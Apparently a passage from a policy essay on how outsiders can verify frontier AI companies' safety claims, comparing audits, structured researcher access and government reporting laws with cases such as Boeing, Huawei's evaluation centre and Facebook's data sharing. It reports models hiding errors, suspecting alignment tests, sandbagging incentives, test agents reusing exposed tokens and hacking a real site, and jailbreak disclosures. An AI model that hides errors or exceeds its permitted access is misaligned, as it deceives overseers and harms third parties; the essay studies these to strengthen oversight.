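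Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and fines them. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

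The effect of these reforms is hard to measure because they applied to every public company at once, which left no comparison group. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who followed procedures so mechanically that they risked missing deeper problems. In Germany, outside the PCAOB's usual territory, Ernst & Young approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of the company's cash probably didn't exist. Such scandals show that an audit can miss an enormous fraud, but they are much weaker evidence of how many frauds audits prevent, since nobody can count the frauds that were never attempted.

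Auditors also promise less than the public thinks. They offer "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no serious misstatement, but many people believe an audit rules out fraud. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding. If an auditor confirmed that Ostler had followed its own testing procedure, some customers would take this to mean that the model was honest.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and those borrowers usually pay the agencies' fees. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled debts, the kind of investment at the centre of the 2008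 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

Neither study was an experiment, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But Griffin and Tang's result is hard to explain by ignorance, because the agency already employed people who knew better. So an AI evaluator could separate the staff who negotiate access with a company from those who write the conclusions.

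### Inspectors on the company's payroll

Boeing's record shows the danger of having inspectors work for the company they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, the agency delegated more and more of this work until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

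Boeing's authorised representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In an internal survey, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who did object. The House committee that investigated the crashes also found cases in which a representative raised a concern inside Boeing but did not report it to the FAA. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

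Investigators documented the Boeing case thoroughly, but they studied it because it went wrong. Commercial flying became far safer over decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work, so delegation does not always lead to regulatory capture. At Boeing, notably, the representatives felt pressure only from the company, since the FAA had come to rely on them and seldom checked their work.

The UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) also belonged to the company it examined, yet it published harsh findings year after year. British phone networks used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried about the risk to national security. Under a 2010 arrangement, Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where specialists could read the company's secret source code and look for weaknesses. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2013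 that this amounted to self-policing. The government then set up an oversight board chaired by a senior intelligence official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the centre worked. Its 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government removed one recruit who failed the vetting. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, decided which products were relevant to national security and wanted each of them examined at least every two years. British security teams approved the building, and Huawei's headquarters approved it as a safe place to keep all of Huawei's source code. Every year Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. It found no major concerns, but it had also approved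 Wirecard's accounts for years before that company's fraud was exposed in 2020, so some readers may want more reassurance than its audit provides.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. By 2019 the board could offer "only limited assurance" and had seen no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The law firm Skadden (2019) called that report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any national government had yet made. The 2020 report disclosed a flaw of "national significance", according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

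These reports are believable partly because they included both reassurance and criticism. A government looking for an excuse to ban Huawei would be unlikely to have begun by reassuring the public, or to have stated in 2019 that it did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. The board, including Huawei's executive, unanimously agreed the 2019 report and said that it contained the full analysis, with no confidential annex. Huawei had a strong reason to tolerate the criticism, because it wanted to keep selling to British networks and the government could stop it.

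The centre still had weaknesses. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. Huawei had also been late to issue the letter that gave the centre its authority to operate. The board reported progress on "binary equivalence", proof that the source code the specialists read produces the software running in the networks. Without such proof, a company could show inspectors secure code and ship different software. AI auditors have the same problem confirming that the model they tested is the one the company uses.

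The criticism did little to improve Huawei's products. In 2021 the board reported sustained progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in software quality. The government had already ordered networks to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027, mainly because American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers.

Boeing and Huawei both paid their inspectors, so payment alone can't explain why the results differed. Huawei could not freely choose the staff of its centre, because the government had to clear them. The government also had a strong say in what they examined, and its officials read the results closely. At Boeing, company managers had most of that power. These are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways, but they suggest that who pays reviewers may matter less than who can replace them and direct their work.

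### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

Inspections can expose confidential information, a problem that AI companies often raise. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, addresses it through "managed access". A chemical plant may hold valuable trade secrets or do legitimate military work, and the inspectors may come from rival countries. In a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another, the host may therefore remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty, and it may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If the host holds anything back, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way.

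Ostler's reviewer could work under similar rules. She would need to choose the 500 tasks herself, at random from the logs, because she could learn little from a sample that Ostler picked. Ostler would mask customers' names and source code before she read the transcripts. If a transcript was too sensitive for her to read even with masking, a program that both sides had examined could check it and report only whether the model had hidden an error.

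Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence that rivals can agree on inspection terms than that inspectors can detect violations. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites, but no state demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Routine visits go only to sites that governments have declared, so they are a poor way to find a secret one. Reviewers would have the same trouble finding a secret model if an AI company let them inspect only the models it had told them about.

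### Which arrangements went with candour

The table sets out which features went with honest reporting and how far the evidence supports each of them.

| Feature | Where it mattered | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The host can't choose or replace the outsider | Present in Gujarat's new system and largely at Huawei's centre; missing at Enron | Strong as part of Gujarat's package, moderate by itself |
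| The outsider's income doesn't depend on pleasing the host | Present in Gujarat's new system; missing at Enron and in borrower-paid ratings | Moderate, since Huawei's centre was candid on Huawei's money |
| Somebody repeats part of the outsider's work | Gujarat's back-checks | Strong as part of the package, suggestive by itself |
| The findings reach somebody with power over the host | Gujarat's worst polluters; Huawei's access to the British market | Moderate |
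| Inspectors can object without fearing for their careers | Missing at Boeing | One well-documented failure |
| The host can mask secrets but doesn't pick the sample | Chemical weapons inspections | Weak, because nobody has tested the strictest rules |

METR has the second feature but lacks the first, since companies choose it and can send it away.

### A plan for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to apply such lessons to frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts with deep access to confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against outside standards. The proposal should be examined carefully because several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, that would probably carry out such audits and so would benefit if demand grew.

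One argument for auditing a whole company is that a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use, or may change a released model's tools and filters after the audit. Huawei's evaluation centre offers some support for this argument. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, but its oversight board worried most about the flawed engineering process behind the products, which no single evaluation could have revealed.

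The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much they can learn from each audit. The cost figures are the proposal's own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Versions of one system and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
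| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of training logs, records of incidents and computing use, and staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
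| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware, through several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began quickly. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were closer in depth to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but covered only one question rather than the whole company.

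At Ostler, an AAL-1 auditor might catch the model hiding an error, but she would largely have to rely on the company's account of how it had trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor would see samples of the training logs and could ask about earlier incidents, so she would have a fair chance of finding the change to the grader. But she would need months, and Ostler plans to release the model in two months. Audits this deep therefore make more sense as a continuing arrangement than as a last check before release.

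The proposal asks for too little on how auditors are chosen and paid. It acknowledges the danger and calls for urgent research into alternatives, such as a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. But it recommends no particular model, and it requires the money to come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above. The audits that companies are likely to buy first would thus still be paid for by the company being audited, which was probably the most damaging feature of Gujarat's old system. The proposal also suggests that insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, where the damage could bankrupt the insurer whatever the auditor had written.

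Other safeguards, such as limits on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client, are sensible but hard to apply to AI. Accountants often use a threshold of 10% or 15%, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below it.

The plan is stronger on checking the auditors. It calls for an oversight body, similar to the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating an audit is the closest equivalent to a back-check and should reveal more than reading the first auditor's files, where the PCAOB has often found mechanical box-ticking. But the proposal reserves unannounced inspections for AAL-4, its most expensive level. Gujarat used surprise visits in a package that cost about $1,300 per plant. Reviewers already working in a company's offices could draw a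 random sample of logs without warning at little extra cost, and there is no obvious reason to wait years for unannounced checks of that kind.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would give companies a stronger reason not to hide things, provided the public knows the audit is under way. The proposal is weaker on publication. The company could publish its own summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, and arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions. Readers would get less than Huawei's oversight board gave them, though the auditor's statement would serve much the same purpose as a redaction statement.

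None of this can work like Gujarat's system while audits remain voluntary, because a company that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the audit. Gujarat could threaten to close a plant that refused, and Britain could shut Huawei out of its networks. Under the proposal, governments would gain some of the same leverage by requiring audits before they buy AI for uses such as health care and defence. The proposal acknowledges that this would not reach a developer that sells nothing to governments.

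## Structured access for outside researchers

Structured access lets outside researchers run their own studies on a company's models or data, under controls such as monitored accounts, and publish the results. A trusted intermediary, by contrast, examines the company and asks the public to rely on her judgement. A researcher might ask Ostler for access to study whether certain ways of grading long tasks teach models to hide errors. She chooses the question, and she doesn't have to assess whether Ostler is a safe company. Other experts can criticise her methods, and can repeat the study if Ostler gives them the same access.

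### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, a researcher sends the model inputs and reads what it writes. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings or the ability to train it further, and "white-box" access opens the whole model to the researcher. The table divides these levels more finely and adds the company's own records.

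| Access | What a researcher can learn | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Ways around its safeguards |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous answers, such as working attacks |
| Raw reasoning traces | Whether the model suspected a test or decided to hide something | Text that rivals could use for training |
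| Word probabilities and fine-tuning (further training) | Rare behaviour and hidden abilities | Details of the model's design, and methods for removing safeguards |
| Weights and internal activity | What inside the model produces a behaviour | Potentially the model itself |
| Logs, training records and internal tests | How often something happens in real use, and why | Customers' data, trade secrets and security gaps |

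The researcher could use the public interface alone to give Ostler's model 3,000 tasks in which some records are bound to go missing. If the model reports the loss every time, she can be 95% confident that it leaves fewer than about one loss in 1,000 unreported on tasks like hers. (With no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.) But the result may not hold for customers' tasks, which may be longer and messier, and she can't run the test until Ostler releases the model.

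Testers who see a model's answers but not its reasoning traces can be too reassured by a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail on purpose by suggesting that high scores might stop its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs.

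Word probabilities help researchers measure how often a model produces rare outputs. If a model would write a particular false sentence once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher might need several hundred thousand attempts to measure that rate, but she can calculate it directly from the probability the model gives each word. These probabilities can also reveal part of the model's design. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the list's length, because the number of mathematically independent sets can't exceed it.

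If Ostler let the researcher control some training, she could take a version of the model from before the grader changed and train one copy with the old grader and one with the new. That experiment would test the safety team's explanation much better than reading more transcripts, though she would have to learn about the grader to run it. She would still need Ostler's logs to measure how often the model hides errors from real customers.

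In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. This undersells black-box testing a little, since researchers have found a good deal of misbehaviour from transcripts alone. Tlaie and Farrell also describe a useful compromise that lets researchers run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights.

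Outside researchers also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones.

Even researchers with deep access may not have the right to publish what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who need written approval to publish. OpenAI treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything testers discover by using them. This includes unreleased versions of a model, so a tester who found something alarming in an early version might still need permission to describe it after the finished model came out.

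### Facebook's faulty data

Social media companies have more experience with structured access than AI companies do. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to share data through Social Science One, an academic group. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* sets out the promised terms, which were strong. Foundations would fund the research, and Facebook could reject a proposal or publication only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the group had to say so publicly.

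These terms didn't help when Facebook gave researchers incomplete data. Its main dataset recorded how people interacted with web links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, roughly half its US users. The Independent reported that researchers had been using the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by noticing that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021).

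The mistake was probably honest, because it made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data in their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and fake news fell from 10% of clicks to 7%. A separate panel of internet users put the true figure for all of Facebook at 2.5%. The 100-share threshold, which was publicly known, caused the rest of the gap and distorted the figure more than the mistake did. People share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so the threshold inflated its share of clicks.

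### Independence by permission

For its next project, Facebook (2020) invited academics to study its effect on that year's US election. The academics would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals, and Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, would observe the whole process. They took no money from the company, controlled the design, and had the final word on interpretation. When the first four papers came out, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had been fully independent throughout.

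Wagner, who had watched more than 500 hours of meetings, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other companies should copy it. He explained why to Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta kept the raw data and ran the analyses, though the academics could check the code. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. It also steered them towards first finishing the papers that its own researchers thought least likely to show large effects, though Wagner acknowledged that these were also the quickest to write.

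Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, since another team had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

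A more serious omission emerged later. One of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues, found that Facebook's usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than a feed that showed the newest posts first. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper did not report 63 emergency changes Meta had made to the feed around the election to suppress misinformation. They estimated from Facebook's link data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period.

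If the changes caused that entire drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary feed would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. This calculation gives an upper limit on the distortion because the drop began partway through the experiment, and the limit is rough because the two papers measured untrustworthiness differently. Pre-registration binds only the researchers, so a company can still change its product during a study. An AI company could just as easily update its model or filters during a test.

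### A legal right to data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers get access to a platform's data. Researchers apply to the regulator to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or children. If it approves them, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

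Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers researchers' access to platform data, has had modest results so far. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described it as helpful but imperfect in a talk reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. About 25 large services now have to comply. The European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access only in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Act does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymised totals in ready-made datasets, which are of little use to researchers who need to read what people wrote.

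In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. Researchers may therefore gain a right to data on how ChatGPT affects its European users. They would probably not gain a right to study a model that only OpenAI's staff use, because the Act regulates services offered to the public.

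### Where confidential data worked

Medicine offers a more encouraging case. In 2011, Medtronic gave Yale University its full patient data from trials of a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery, after surgeons had accused the company of playing down the product's harms. Medtronic paid for the project, but Yale ran it and commissioned two separate teams to analyse the data. Both teams published in 2013 and found little or no meaningful advantage over an ordinary bone graft and a possible increase in cancer risk, although there were too few cancer cases to be sure. One team also found that earlier journal articles had reported the trials selectively. Yale then opened the data to other researchers.

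Medtronic could not easily have handed over only its best trials, because US regulators had overseen many of the company's trials and knew they existed. Outsiders have no comparable record of an AI company's internal tests and training runs.

The US Census Bureau addresses the leakage problem at its research data centres, where approved researchers study confidential records about people and businesses on the bureau's own systems. The researchers swear to protect the data for life and can go to prison for disclosing it. Officials check results before releasing them to make sure nobody can identify a person or company from them. The officials can't block a paper because its conclusions are awkward, and OpenAI's power of approval would be less worrying if it were as narrow.

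### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a released model without asking the company, but its terms may forbid this. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow set rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for safe harbours in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Without a safe harbour, the people most likely to keep testing are those who have little to lose or who hide their identity.

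Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, often require confidentiality. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, that could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Participants sign NDAs. Anthropic's bars them from discussing even fixed flaws without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria.

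Once a company has fixed a flaw, keeping it secret mostly protects the company, which can praise its safeguards while everyone who has beaten them has to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field and would like easier terms, but their proposal is sensible. They would keep the prompts and dangerous answers secret, let researchers describe the flaw in general terms after a fix, and always allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already comes close to this for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can report one without an NDA, tell other companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing, though Anthropic doesn't pay them.

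Refusing all reports is even worse. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 with evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### The security case for keeping researchers out

Each outside tester adds a risk that a model or its secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and that someone who works with several companies might accidentally carry know-how between them.

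Accidents have also happened during outside tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had exceeded their limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company. To imitate a real attacker, the institute had switched off safeguards and given the agents internet access without telling them how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website that happened to share a name with the test's fictional target.

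OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it permits internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should monitor models, stop them and report incidents. The response did not itself set any rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set firm requirements, but for the company's own research. They include stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol are trained or tested with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which a university lab would struggle to match.

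These incidents justify strict controls on powerful models, but they are a poor argument for keeping outsiders away, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff let models reach real systems during tests that same summer. A company can also reduce the risk by letting researchers work on its premises or servers, with logged access and only the permissions each study needs. Secure enclaves, a kind of sealed computing environment, may eventually help too. The drawback of hosting a test is that the company can watch it and might train its next model to pass. OpenAI says it has given some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. That should be standard wherever a test would lose its value if the company saw it.

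### Who selects the data

Researchers can satisfy most of the six tests for a credible disclosure and still reach a false conclusion if the company chooses which data they see. Suppose Ostler's model hides errors in 2% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and a fifth of its tasks are long. The overall rate is 3.6%. Ostler gives a researcher 10,000 genuine logs but withholds those from long tasks, because they contain the most customer data. She finds a rate of about 2%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. Although her work is competent, independent and unedited by the company, her estimate is only slightly more than half the true rate. More logs from short tasks would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

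She could avoid this by drawing her own random sample, as chemical weapons inspectors may do with buildings, provided Ostler also gave her a count of all its tasks by length and customer. If some logs had to stay secret, she could report how many and of what kind. Like Giglietto, she would also need an outside source to check the data against. Ostler should also tell her about every change to the model during the study.

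Who chooses the question matters for the same reason. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

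Wagner's experience at Meta suggests that the list matters because outsiders often don't know to ask for something until an insider mentions it. Employees are less likely to mention it if the company has to join the conversation.

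## Reports to governments

Ostler can refuse an evaluator or a researcher, but it can't lawfully ignore a valid subpoena. Governments have rarely used that power on AI companies. Officials probably learn most about unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements, under which a company gives a government laboratory access to its model and can end that access at any time. A few laws also require reports and set their subject and deadline, but the company writes the text. Compelled evidence, such as documents obtained by subpoena, gives officials the most control, because they choose what to ask for and can go to court if the company refuses.

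### A blueprint from 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and fairly complete account of how such reporting could work. It sorts a developer's information into three categories. Information about development and deployment, such as upcoming training runs and what the company rewards a model for doing, would go only to governments. Information about risks and harms, including near misses, and information about safeguards, including cases where they failed, would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own, which gives each company a selfish reason to join.

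Any agency that receives these reports would need to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the legal authority to act and be independent. Kolt and colleagues described this combination as a new capability that governments would have to develop.

The scheme is difficult to apply to Ostler. Under it, Ostler should tell rivals about its model's habit of hiding errors, because that is a risk, and tell only the government about the change to the grader, because that is a training detail. But the safety team thinks the grader caused the habit, and a rival that doesn't know this may make the same mistake. Kolt and colleagues admitted that the categories overlap considerably and did not propose a precise boundary.

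### Testing by agreement

The U.S. government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it, but Tom's Hardware reports that its main work hardly changed. It still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release. Developments Today's *From Mocking Safety Tests to Rebuilding Them* reports about 40 evaluations in total, many of them on models with safeguards reduced or removed.

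The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release. When it first published results, in May 2024, it referred to the five models it had tested by the names of colours, so readers learned that a model could answer expert-level chemistry questions but not which company had developed it. Its August 2026 account of Mythos 5 was far more useful because it named the model and described its bad behaviour.

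In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government can't approve or block a launch under this scheme. A release after a government review therefore gives outsiders little assurance that the model is safe, because the testers may have found serious problems and been unable to stop it.

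CAISI is also politically vulnerable. As of May 2026, Congress had not written it into law (Claims Journal, 2026), so a later administration could abolish it fairly easily. Officials pushed out its previous director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers the largest models offered in Europe, and most frontier developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act in another way. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) summarises the rules for company staff. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the New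 York penalties as they stood before the final amendments of March 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same companies | Developers that use at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model offered in the EU |
| To whom | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
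| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework and release reports; anonymised yearly totals of incidents from 2027 | The company's safety framework | Summaries of the company's framework and model reports, where needed |
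| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

The state laws could still be struck down or overridden. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

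A Californian incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, so officials might not learn why the incident happened. The European code requires much more. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report on the root cause and the chain of events within 60 days of resolving it.

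SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including models the public has never used. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The office already has a confidential channel for them, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the summaries are only as good as the companies' own assessments, and METR needed more than a summary to find an overly small survey and a miscounted answer in one of Anthropic's assessments.

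Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can check what companies tell it by demanding documents, testing a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and it may fine a company that refuses access. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to inspect a company's logs, so the state relies mainly on penalties for lying or failing to report.

That penalty is small. Suppose Ostler earns $2 billion a year and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover an incident it didn't report. The expected fine in California is at most $100,000 for one violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue. In the EU it could be as much as $6 million, or about 26 hours of revenue. Bad publicity might hurt Ostler more than either fine, and California could count several violations. Still, a Californian fine alone would not deter a company with much to hide. A smaller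 frontier developer has even less to fear, because SB 53 requires it to report incidents but applies the civil penalty only to large developers.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never trigger it. In July, Hugging Face detected and shut down an intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED.

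### A hack below the threshold

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm to have occurred: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report to California until somebody was hurt. The European code treats the same theft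 as a serious breach and gives the developer five days to report it.

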